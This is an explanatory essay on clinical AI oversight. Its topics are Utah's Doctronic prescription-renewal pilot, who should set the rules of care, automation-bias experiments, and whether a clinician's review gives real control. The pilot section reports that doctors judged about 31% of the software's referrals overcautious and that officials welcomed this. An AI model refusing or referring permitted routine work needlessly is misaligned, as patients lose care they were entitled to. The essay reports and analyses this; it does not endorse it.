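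A patient who wants a renewal opens an account, proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. She then answers questions about whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and relevant tests. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the software approves 30, 60 or 90 more days and the pharmacy receives a prescription labelled as coming from AI. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point.

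Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 entries on the list of eligible drugs, though some accounts give 191. The list includes amlodipine, a common calcium channel blocker, as well as antidepressants, contraceptives and diabetes tablets. It excludes injections and short courses of antibiotics. The software may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

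Human review loosens in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks every decision afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. The signed agreement requires doctors to check every case in the middle phase, although Doctronic has described checking only 10%.

### The first five months

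Press reports say that doctors agreed with either 91% or 97% of the software's renewals. Both figures come from the data sheet Utah published in May 2026, but they measure different things. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report the results, which work out as follows for every 100 requests.

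| Software's decision | Requests | Doctors' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72 | The first doctor agreed in about 66 (91%). In the other 6 or so, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result |
| Renew, after a second doctor looked at the doubtful cases | The same 72 | At least one of the two doctors agreed in about 70 (97%) |
| Refer to a doctor | 28 | Doctors found about 19 referrals appropriate (69%) and about 9 overcautious (31%) |

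The 91% is the more informative figure. Second doctors looked only at renewals that the first had questioned and did not recheck the 66 approved ones, some of which they might also have questioned. Their review could therefore raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Both figures also depend on the information that the software collected. If it failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewers may not have known about it.

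All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Even if each judged honestly, they have an interest in the outcome, and the pilot's expansion depends on their agreement. The state replies partly that it checks the disagreements. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the disagreements carried at most minor-to-moderate risk on a published scale. Doctronic supplied that analysis. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users.

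Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, complained in March that nobody planned an independent evaluation. Fierce Healthcare reports that Utah has since begun one. In October the state announced outside evaluators for its health pilots, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). The evaluators' findings will be more useful than the agreement rates, especially if they cover what happened to patients.

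The pilot's sample size is a separate problem. Press accounts give the published percentages without case counts, and the pilot was still in its first phase seven months into the partnership. If that phase held to its 250 patients, it could reveal common mistakes but would probably miss rare ones. If the software seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing no such case among 250 patients would be about 78% (0.999^250). Among the 1,250 patients of the first two phases, it would be about 29%.

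Monthly sampling would make such errors harder to find. At the rates in the five-month figures, 1,000 requests would produce about 720 renewals, including roughly 22 that neither of two doctors would have approved on the information available. A 10% sample would include about two of these, and only after the patients had received their tablets. Most of the 22 might be harmless, since a doctor's wanting a laboratory result does not show that the drug is dangerous, but the early sample is too small to show how many are.

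Advocates can answer that every new drug and device reaches wider use before doctors have seen its rarest harms, and that phased release limits the damage while evidence accumulates. This argument depends on a clear test for moving to the next phase. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the software, how often it approves requests and, later, how fast it renews prescriptions and how satisfied customers are. It sets no targets for these measures. State officials have said only that the software must show consistent safety before the first phase ends.

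The earlier evidence was also a poor match for the task. In its application, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits in which its AI and clinicians chose the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. The company's two founders co-wrote the study, which tested diagnosis of new complaints rather than renewal of long-term medicines. To answer the American Medical Association's second question, a clinic would need evidence about renewals.

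### The licensing board and the missing records

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On April 20, 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend it immediately. They argued that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment to adjust doses and check for side effects and new drug interactions. They also warned against letting "AI or other financial motivations" override the duty to patients.

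State officials refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They wrote that a doctor was still approving every renewal, so the service already met the standard of care. They reminded the members that the board is advisory and suggested that a letter written outside a public meeting bypassed the state's open-meetings law. They also offered to share data on agreement and referral rates, and later set up a joint working group.

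The officials' answer is valid for the first phase but does not address the board's main objection, which is about the assessment itself. Under the agreement, a doctor will eventually review only a sample of renewals, so the quality of the software's interview will matter far more than it did in April.

The dispute then turned to the information available to the software. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it does not reliably show whether her kidneys are failing, whether a hospital stopped the drug last month or whether she is pregnant, all of which a full health record may contain. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options: requiring access to the record or a free telehealth visit, recommending one of them and noting why patients decline, or leaving the pilot unchanged. It chose the second because a requirement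 would exclude many people who have no regular doctor and whom the pilot might help most.

The office also argued that the list already excludes the drugs for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is the weakest part of its case, because the same memorandum proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, and current laboratory values before later refills of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. It also calls for removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. HealthDay reports that the state has dropped two drugs from the list.

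Officials also found a problem with Doctronic's terms of service, which claimed that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and denied that using the service created a doctor–patient relationship. The terms capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice waiver removed and the cap lifted for claims about renewals because, it argued, the company was exercising the kind of clinical judgement that makes doctors liable. Otherwise patients could keep the right to sue, which the agreement protects, but gain little by suing.

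### Limits that a clinician sets

A different design leaves the patient's own clinician in control of the limits. For example, in UpDoc's insulin-dosing system, which the FDA cleared in 2025, a fixed protocol determines the dose and the language model only communicates with the patient.

Insulin suits such a protocol. A common rule for long-acting insulin is to add two units every three days until the morning glucose reaches its target, and to cut the dose after a low reading. The clinician can choose the target, the size of each step and the maximum dose for each patient. The language model may misinterpret what the patient reports, but it cannot make up a dose.

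In Utah, by contrast, the company and the state set the limits for everyone who applies, and the doctor who first prescribed the drug takes no part in the renewal. Feedback is also slower, because a diabetic patient's glucose readings show within days whether a dose was right, while a renewal interview doesn't measure whether amlodipine still controls the 52-year-old's blood pressure. A commentator quoted by Drug Topics (2026) made the same point about lisinopril, another blood-pressure drug, saying that the pharmacist can take a reading and Doctronic's system cannot. Readings from a home cuff could fill some of this gap for patients who own one.

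Doctor-set limits are harder to scale, however, because they require a clinician who knows the patient, and the Utah pilot's intended users may not have one. Choosing between the two designs is therefore partly a choice between offering those patients a weaker safeguard and offering them no service.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

Mello also warned of scope creep, in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny it first received. Doctronic already plans to widen its service. Its founders hope to add injectable drugs, including the GLP-1 medicines used for diabetes, after the system proves safe, and say they can tune the software to approve more of the requests it now refers. Such tuning would change the threshold for approval, and patients would have no way of noticing. State officials welcomed overcaution in a new system and wrote that they were not rushing to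 reduce it.

The state has also widened the programme, announcing agreements with three more companies on October 5, 2026 (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). August AI will renew prescriptions after checks that include screening for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness will use questionnaire answers to assign diagnosis codes and draft pelvic-floor exercise plans. Nolla Health will issue first prescriptions for mild to moderate acne, which Doctronic may not do for any condition.

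Nolla's software scores a scan of the patient's face and uses the score and her medical history to choose among eight creams and gels. A doctor checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, the next 400 patients' in weekly reviews after they go out, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. Every prescription carries a clinician's name, although no clinician wrote it. The company's chief executive argues that the drugs' side effects are mostly redness, dryness or peeling, and that pharmacies sell some of the drugs without a prescription.

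Advocates can fairly reply that this is expansion under a new agreement with its own review period, rather than a vendor quietly changing its product. The state also changed its procedure after the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. August AI and Expect Fitness need written permission from regulators before they reduce human oversight. Still, Doctronic's renewals provide little evidence about whether another company's software can diagnose acne, so AI has to earn authority for each new task separately.

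Mello's commentary raised a problem that better accuracy would not fix. Doctors use the expiry of a prescription to bring patients in, and at the visit they may find a problem unrelated to the drug. Doctronic's patients must still see a clinician at intervals, but renewing a prescription no longer prompts a visit. A woman with a regular doctor could miss a cancer screening as a result, while a woman without one might not have had a visit anyway. Utah plans to measure the effects on different groups of patients in later phases of the pilot.

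## The view that public bodies, not software makers, must set the rules of care

Doctors' organisations and AI companies disagree about who should approve a prescription, but some lawyers, ethicists and human-rights officials are more concerned with who wrote the rules behind it. They think the main loss of control is collective, because a society can lose its say over what care patients get even if a clinician signs every order.

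Suppose the 52-year-old's clinic buys software that drafts prescriptions. The software classes her as high or low risk, lists some drugs and ticks one of them. Her doctor reads the draft, agrees and signs. The doctor can change any of this for her, but thousands of other doctors use the same product. If most of them accept the ticked drug, the vendor has in effect written a prescribing policy.

People who hold this view can disagree about whether doctors must sign each decision. They could let software renew prescriptions on its own if a legislature or regulator had set the conditions after public discussion. They could also object to a clinic where doctors sign everything but a company has chosen the thresholds and has not disclosed them.

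### How design acts as regulation

Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, made the general argument in "Code Is Law" (*Harvard Magazine*, 2000). He argued that software, like government, regulates people, because its design determines what its users can do. For example, programmers could build an online identity system that lets a woman prove she is an adult without revealing anything else, or one that also discloses her name, address and profession. Their choice determines how much privacy users have. Lessig wrote that "the code regulates" and that the only choice left is "whether we collectively will have a role" in what the programmers decide.

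In a clinic, design constrains a doctor more in some places than in others.

| Design choice | What the doctor sees | What she must do to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected option | One drug already ticked | Untick it and choose another |
| List of options | Four drugs on a menu | Know that a fifth exists and search for it |
| Threshold for "high risk" | An alert for some patients and nothing for the rest | Notice a patient who triggered no alert |
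| Training target, the quantity the software learned to predict | A score labelled "need" | Find out what the score really measures |

A ticked box is closer to advice than to law because a doctor can untick it in a second, but an algorithm's training target is much harder to contest. The Council of Europe's *Report on the application of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2024) recounts a study, published in *Science* in October 2019, of an algorithm that many US health systems used to guide decisions about care. Its designers had used the cost of care to stand in for the need for care. Because the US system spent less on black patients than on white patients with the same need, the algorithm rated the white patients as sicker. The researchers found this by comparing groups of patients, and a doctor looking at one patient's score could hardly have discovered it.

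*Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) applies Lessig's argument to medicine. Developers choose the training data, the loss function (the formula that defines an error during training) and the layout of the screen. Aiersilan argues that these choices direct a doctor's attention and so act as a form of medical regulation before any legislature or court intervenes. The paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure how much design affects what doctors do.

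Aiersilan also accepts that the comparison with law is imperfect. A statute's wording is the same for everyone until a legislature amends it, but a language model can give different answers to the same question, and some systems keep changing after a hospital installs them. Because a regulator cannot approve the "rule" after one inspection, Aiersilan wants continuous auditing of systems in use.

A software maker's design choices can also affect which laws apply to its product. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a study of patient-support chatbots in the European Union, examines how these choices shape whether a chatbot counts as a medical device and, if so, its risk class. A company therefore has some influence over how strictly regulators treat its product.

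Laws that address only the doctor may have unintended effects on design and use. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a two-stage model in which a firm designs a tool and doctors then decide when to consult it. The tool is less accurate for some groups of patients, and the law holds doctors liable for discrimination when they rely on it. In the model, doctors respond by consulting the tool for fewer patients from those groups, even if its accuracy stays the same. Nobody has shown that real doctors behave this way, but the model gives legislators a reason to regulate the tool's makers as well as its users.

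### Doctor and software as one responsible unit

Aiersilan's remedy is a new standard of care that treats the doctor and the AI together as "the singular responsible diagnostic entity". Aiersilan reasons that both make confident mistakes. Language models produce plausible falsehoods, and doctors settle on a diagnosis too early or look for evidence that confirms it. Each could catch the other's errors if the hospital made them challenge each other's conclusions.

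In the proposed workflow, the AI ranks the possible diagnoses. The doctor sees both this ranking and the patient's original data, so she does not depend on the software's account of the data. She must justify agreeing or disagreeing with the ranking before anyone acts. Aiersilan proposes paying doctors for the time this takes and having hospitals protect those who override a flawed recommendation.

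Suppose the pair misses the old letter about the 52-year-old's swollen throat and prescribes her an ACE inhibitor, and she nearly suffocates. She cannot sue the pair, which has no money, no insurance and no legal existence. A medical board cannot discipline it either, because only the doctor has a license. The patient would have to rely on the claims Aiersilan describes as collapsing into one another: negligence against the doctor, vicarious liability against the hospital for its staff, and product liability against the manufacturer. These claims may overlap when software and doctor reason together, but each is against someone who can pay.

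Courts treat some groups, such as companies and partnerships, as single parties. A legislature could similarly make the doctor, hospital and vendor jointly liable and leave them to divide the damages. Aiersilan does not propose this, and instead keeps the doctor as "the ultimate interpretive authority" with formal moral responsibility. In practice, then, the single party would probably be the doctor.

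This outcome conflicts with the paper's own premise. If developers regulate care through design, they should be among those who answer for it, yet the responsible unit includes only the doctor and the software. The protection for doctors who override the software is also incomplete, because it covers only those who reject a flawed recommendation. A doctor may learn only afterwards whether a recommendation was flawed, and a careful doctor will sometimes reject a sound one.

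The proposal makes more sense as a rule about testing. Hospitals could measure how well doctors and software perform together, since patients receive the combined result. They could do this without changing who is responsible.

### Are developers bound by professional standards?

The human-rights version of the argument starts from the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, a treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in 1997. The Council has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Article 4 of the convention requires any intervention in the health field to proceed "in accordance with relevant professional obligations and standards". This raises the question of whether software makers must also meet those standards if their software performs part of the intervention.

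In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Doctor-Patient Relationship* (2021), a report for the Council's bioethics committee, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute concluded that this was unclear. He asked whether a chatbot that sorts patients by urgency is a "person" performing a "medical act" and, if it isn't, how anyone can guarantee that a professional bound by the standards is involved. He thought that any reduction in professional oversight caused by AI could be viewed as a violation of Article 4.

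The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) allows two readings of Article 4. It says that the article applies to health care professionals and not to other people who have to perform medical acts, "for example in an emergency", which would exclude a software company. But the example suggests that the drafters were thinking of a passer-by giving first aid, who has no time to train and no commercial interest in the patient. The report also defines an intervention broadly, as covering all medical acts, and the article's wording concerns the intervention rather than the person. On this second reading, a chatbot that diagnoses a patient has to meet professional standards whoever built it. The report states that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so the question remains open.

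Mittelstadt's deeper concern is that doctors' duties could lapse when software replaces part of their expertise. A doctor's first obligation is to her patient, while an institution also has legitimate interests in cost and efficiency. With such software, the job of protecting the patient passes to the supplier, which is outside the profession and not trained in its norms. He therefore called for strict testing before clinics use these systems, and for the Council to introduce binding requirements where AI clearly affects rights under the convention. He also suggested a public register for patients that lists each medical AI system in use with its purpose, supplier, training data and test results.

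In its 2024 report, the Council of Europe's committee on biomedicine and health was more practical about responsibility. It wrote that developers and health professionals share it, with developers responsible for ethical design and professionals for using the system as instructed. The committee wants developers held accountable for their systems' errors, and it suggests that professionals who follow their training and the relevant guidelines could be indemnified, meaning someone else would cover the cost of claims against them. Unlike Aiersilan's unit, this arrangement gives the patient identifiable people to hold responsible.

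However, the committee did not say that Article 4 binds developers. Its chapter on professional standards ends with a list of duties for health professionals and health care providers, including working with developers towards shared responsibility and liability. The report is guidance, and it states that new rules are still needed for systems that keep learning.

Even a clear answer on Article 4 would have limited force. Individuals cannot use the convention to bring a case before the European Court of Human Rights, although the same facts may also breach the older European Convention on Human Rights, which does allow individual cases. The newer convention binds only states that have ratified it. The United States helped to prepare it and is eligible to sign it but has not ratified it, so it does not apply to Utah's pilot.

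Article 4 also does not require public bodies to write the standards. According to the commentary, some countries leave professional codes to the state and others to the profession. Article 28, on public debate, supports this view more strongly. It calls for states to discuss fundamental questions about medicine with the public, and according to the commentary, "society's views must be ascertained as far as possible". States choose how to do this, so a consultation that changes nothing might satisfy the article.

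### Would public bodies do better?

Medicine already follows many rules that patients had no part in choosing. A committee of specialists set the 7.5% threshold for early blood-pressure medication, and private insurers choose much of what they pay for. The Council of Europe's *Professional ethics in medicine* describes medicine as a self-governing profession. If a rule of care is legitimate only when the public has had a say in it, many existing rules are not legitimate.

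Supporters of the view can answer that others can at least read a guideline and argue with it. A cardiologist who thinks 7.5% is too high can publish her reasons, and a doctor can depart from the number for a particular patient. In *The Code Is the Law*, Lessig (1999) asked for the same openness from companies that keep their code secret: "Let them publish their regulations, so the regulated can choose." But this answer weakens the original claim, because a vendor could publish its thresholds, defaults and training targets without any public body writing them. Patients would still have little choice, because the hospital buys the software. The answer is also a weak defence of insurers, whose criteria can be as hard to see as a vendor's.

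Private companies have also long shaped care. Drug makers decide which compounds to develop and which doses to test, and device makers decide how a pump responds to a reading. Regulators check these products before sale, and few people call the result a loss of democratic control. On this argument, clinical AI should be treated like other products and needs no special theory.

One US case supports both sides. In January 2020, the Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion, which sold electronic health records, would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. The company had taken payments from an opioid manufacturer to build alerts that prompted doctors to consider treatments for pain, and had promoted the scheme by pointing to the extra sales it would bring. Doctors still chose and signed every prescription. The case shows that a software maker can sell influence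 over care through the design of a screen, and that ordinary laws against kickbacks can reach this conduct, though the alerts had run for about three years by then. Those laws would not have applied if the company had built the same alerts without payment.

The most practical objection is that public bodies are slow. European justice ministers proposed a bioethics convention in June 1990, and the treaty opened for signature almost seven years later. It took effect in Armenia only in February 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on human rights and biomedicine*. Mittelstadt wrote in December 2021 that artificial systems diagnosing and treating patients with minimal human involvement seemed "far in the distance". Less than five years later, Utah approved a pilot in which software issues first prescriptions for acne. Rules written at the treaty's pace would have come too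 late to shape the pilot, and banning it in the meantime would have left patients without a doctor worse off.

Public bodies don't have to write every threshold. The convention's drafters set a general duty and let its content follow the state of medical knowledge, which they expected to change. A legislature could likewise require vendors to publish their thresholds and report any changes, while specialists continued to argue about the numbers. Lessig himself thought it proper to let the market develop first and then test its products against constitutional values. The danger of waiting is that hospital staff build their work around a product, which makes it expensive to change later.

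Public bodies can also act quickly without giving the public much say, as Utah did when it started the Doctronic pilot before telling its own medical licensing board. A health ministry that pays for care has a financial interest in cheaper software, just as a vendor does in selling it. Having a public agency set the rules instead of a company therefore gives patients more control only if the agency must publish its reasons and hear objections before the software is used in their care.

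## Does a clinician's review give real control?

Patients depend on someone to notice when the software gets their case wrong, whether a legislature or a vendor writes the rules of care. The American College of Physicians and the American Medical Association's June policies give that job to a clinician. Utah gave it to Doctronic's doctors in the first phase of its renewal pilot. But a required signature guards against only one of the two ways a reviewer can fail.

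A doctor may accept a wrong recommendation, such as the ACE inhibitor for the 52-year-old whose throat had once swollen. A doctor may also miss a problem because the software did not flag it and so gave the doctor nothing to review, as with the hospital patients whose sepsis triggered no alert. Research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found both errors among people using older automation in aviation and monitoring tasks.

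### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers test reviewers by giving them cases with known answers and making some of the software's advice wrong on purpose. The best-known experiment is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and placed each in a BI-RADS category, the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

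| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an early mammography study in which incorrect prompts from older detection software led readers to miss cancers they had found without the software.

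In another 2023 study, clinicians working through written cases made the right diagnosis 73.0% of the time without AI help, McKnight's Senior Living reports. Predictions from a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

Language models raise a further worry because they present mistakes in fluent, confident prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 participating doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what these models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unchanged, while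 the other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors given the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

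Each wrong recommendation probably had a larger effect than these averages suggest. Three of the six cases had correct advice in both groups, so if the whole gap came from the other three, the gap in those cases was about twice as wide. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors in the flawed group may never have read an error. But the comparison group had correct advice rather than none, so the gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. It does not show how much worse the doctors did than they would have done without advice.

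Doctors may also keep trusting software after the results contradict it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians saw an AI's erroneous classifications alongside information about how well a treatment had worked. The treatment worked equally well in both groups in one experiment and in neither group in another. The physicians did not use this information to override the AI in either experiment, and in the second they did not notice that the treatment was useless. A doctor who reviews outcomes afterwards using the software's categories may therefore not see that the categories are wrong.

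#### Does experience protect a reviewer?

Whether a clinician's review gives real control may depend on experience, but the evidence conflicts. In a 2023 study, senior radiologists resisted wrong AI suggestions better than juniors did, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often. The same paper describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while incorrect advice lowered accuracy below its starting level. But Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in a review of complacency, argue that experts are no better protected than amateurs because complacency is partly "learned carelessness". They cite a 2023 crossover trial in which clinicians at every level of expertise were vulnerable.

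The Pakistani trial is a warning against relying on training in AI, as distinct from clinical experience. Wrong advice still misled doctors who had received twenty hours of instruction, which is more than most hospitals could give every doctor. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect of the wrong advice without eliminating it.

#### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

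*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in computational pathology, found much less automation bias, about 7%, counting only errors that participants were unlikely to have made without the software. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it brought participants' answers closer to the software's wrong output. The researchers caution that they had few cases of automation bias and may have missed an effect on frequency.

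*A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that many experiments recruit the wrong people. Nine of the studies it covers found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine gave unfamiliar questions, such as whether a criminal will reoffend, to online workers, who are paid by the task and have little reason to be careful. All four studies that found no bias gave experts a task from their own work. But weak incentives cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologists in the 2023 study were experts reading mammograms and still showed automation bias.

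A stronger reason for caution is that researchers deliberately include much more wrong advice than a hospital would accept. In most of these experiments, a quarter to a half of the advice was wrong. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in trauma care, explains that it made three of its twelve recommendations wrong as a compromise, with enough errors to measure over-reliance but few enough that participants would keep trusting the system.

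Doctors in practice could catch more or fewer errors than the participants did. A doctor in her own clinic knows the patient and will answer for the result, which should make her more careful. But errors may be so rare that she sees 200 good drafts in a row before a bad one, whereas the radiologists had seen only ten. The experiments show that wrong advice can mislead competent, trained clinicians, but not what share of errors a hospital's own doctors will catch.

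### The arithmetic of review

That share is one of four numbers that determine how many mistakes reach patients. The others are the software's error rate, the number of seconds a reviewer spends on each case, and the number of cases she therefore completes in an hour.

Errors reaching patients per hour = cases per hour × the software's error rate × the share of errors the reviewer misses.

The figures in this example are invented. A clinic's software drafts prescription renewals and gets 5% of them wrong. A doctor who spends 30 seconds on each draft reviews 120 an hour, about 6 of them wrong. If she catches 30% of the errors, about 4 wrong prescriptions an hour reach patients (120 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 4.2). If she spends three minutes on each and catches 80%, she reviews 20 an hour, and one wrong prescription reaches a patient every five hours (20 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.2 an hour). The table compares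 four ways of handling 1,000 drafts.

| Arrangement | Doctor's time | Wrong drafts | Caught | Reach patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds on every draft, 30% caught | 8 hours 20 minutes | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| 3 minutes on every draft, 80% caught | 50 hours | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Better software, 30 seconds on every draft, 10% caught | 8 hours 20 minutes | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 minutes on the riskiest 200 drafts, 80% of their errors caught | 10 hours | 50, of which 40 are among the 200 | 32 | 18 |

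Careful review of everything takes almost 42 extra hours of a doctor's time and stops 25 more errors, or one for every 100 minutes. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the errors. A hospital would gladly spend 100 minutes to prevent a fatal bleed, but perhaps not to prevent a duplicate box of tablets.

Patients are safer with the better software than under careful review of the poorer software, even though the doctor catches only one error per 1,000 signatures. I have assumed that she becomes less alert as errors become rare, which complacency research makes plausible but the experiments above did not measure. On these numbers, nearly all the safety comes from the software, not her signature. People who think that a clinician must decide could not call this meaningful human control, even though patients are safer.

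Review also introduces errors. If the doctor wrongly rejects 1% of the good drafts, 9 or 10 of every 950 patients with a valid renewal will lose it or wait for it. If the two kinds of mistake were equally harmful, that would offset most of the benefit of catching 15 errors under the 30-second arrangement.

Doctors take far longer than thirty seconds when they work through a case. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 spent an average of 519 seconds on each case and those without it spent 565, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison is loose because diagnosis is harder than a refill, but 519 seconds per case allows only about seven cases an hour.

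*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experimental system that completes the work-up of an emergency patient, from choosing tests to naming a diagnosis, in a median of 2.2 seconds. If a doctor takes 519 seconds a case, a hospital would need more than 230 doctors to keep up with one copy running continuously. No hospital receives patients that fast, but reviewers' time is expensive, and a manager under pressure will try to cut it.

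Janhonen and colleagues distinguish decision support from decision substitution, in which a clinician adopts the algorithm's recommendation with little or no assessment of her own. Productivity pressure can turn a product sold as support into substitution. They argue that substitution also occurs whenever an algorithm is too complex for anyone to assess the reasons for its recommendation within a reasonable clinical time frame. By this test, the time a clinician has for review matters more than the arrangement described in the hospital's policy.

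### Why a low override rate proves little

A hospital checking its reviewers will probably look first at how often they reject the software's output. Suppose two clinics each handle 1,000 drafts, and doctors at each override 20, or 2%.

- At the first clinic, 25 drafts are wrong. The doctors catch 20 of them, and 5 reach patients.
- At the second, 100 drafts are wrong. The doctors also catch 20, and 80 reach patients.

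In this invented example, a 2% override rate could mean that the software is good and the doctors are alert, or that the software is poor and the doctors sign nearly everything. A high rate could mean that the software is bad, or that the doctors dislike it and reject sound advice. The 91% agreement rate in Utah's renewal pilot is ambiguous in the same way, because Doctronic's doctors could have reached it either by approving good renewals or by approving renewals too readily.

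To tell these explanations apart, the hospital needs to estimate how many errors its reviewers accepted. It could ask a second doctor to decide a random sample of accepted cases without seeing the software's answer. It could also insert a few test cases with known mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch, as the experimenters did. Both methods take time, and test cases need safeguards so that no wrong order reaches a real patient.

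There is little published evidence on how often clinicians accept or override AI advice. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions in the review by Strong and colleagues, only six measured whether clinicians changed their decisions or whether the decisions were safe, a category that includes how often they accepted or overrode advice. Of all 140 studies in the review, 57 measured trust, and 41 of those relied on clinicians' own reports, which can be inaccurate. In the 2023 crossover trial that Janhonen and colleagues cite, nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance were associated with its misleading effect, yet every clinician interviewed denied having been misled.

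The evidence from everyday colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, concerns how often doctors use detection software rather than how often they override it. The software draws a box on the screen around anything that may be a polyp. In one study, doctors could choose whether to use it and switched it on in only 52.1% of examinations, and it did not improve detection, according to Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. Some doctors in a Norwegian trial found the software's sound signal disturbing. Such doctors act independently of the software, but patients may lose whatever benefit it offers as a result.

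*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial, in real clinics, of a chatbot that assisted patients and doctors at the point of referral to a specialist. A statistical classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not. Five parts of the consultation, including diagnosis and treatment plans, also did not differ significantly between the two groups. This is good evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but weaker evidence that they caught its mistakes. A few copied errors would hardly alter the overall pattern, and the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the doctors usually agreed.

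### Whether reviewers keep their skills

Review requires a clinician who could have made the decision herself. If she loses that ability by using the software, her review will weaken over the years, even if she has plenty of time for each case. The best evidence on this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy because it has a simple measure of skill, the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

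#### The Polish study

Budzyń and colleagues started the debate with a study published in 2025. Four Polish centres introduced AI detection software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then randomly assigned examinations, by date, to be done with or without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. According to Zhou's review for the American College of Gastroenterology, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), the 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

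This does not prove that the software caused the drop. The centres randomised the later examinations to AI or no AI, but the researchers compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, makes several criticisms. The patients in the two periods differed, and statistical adjustment may not have fully corrected for this. It is unclear whether all the later patients had been randomly assigned to examinations without AI. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. Detection was also low, at 25.7% overall against a US target of 35%, so the result may not apply to doctors who find more.

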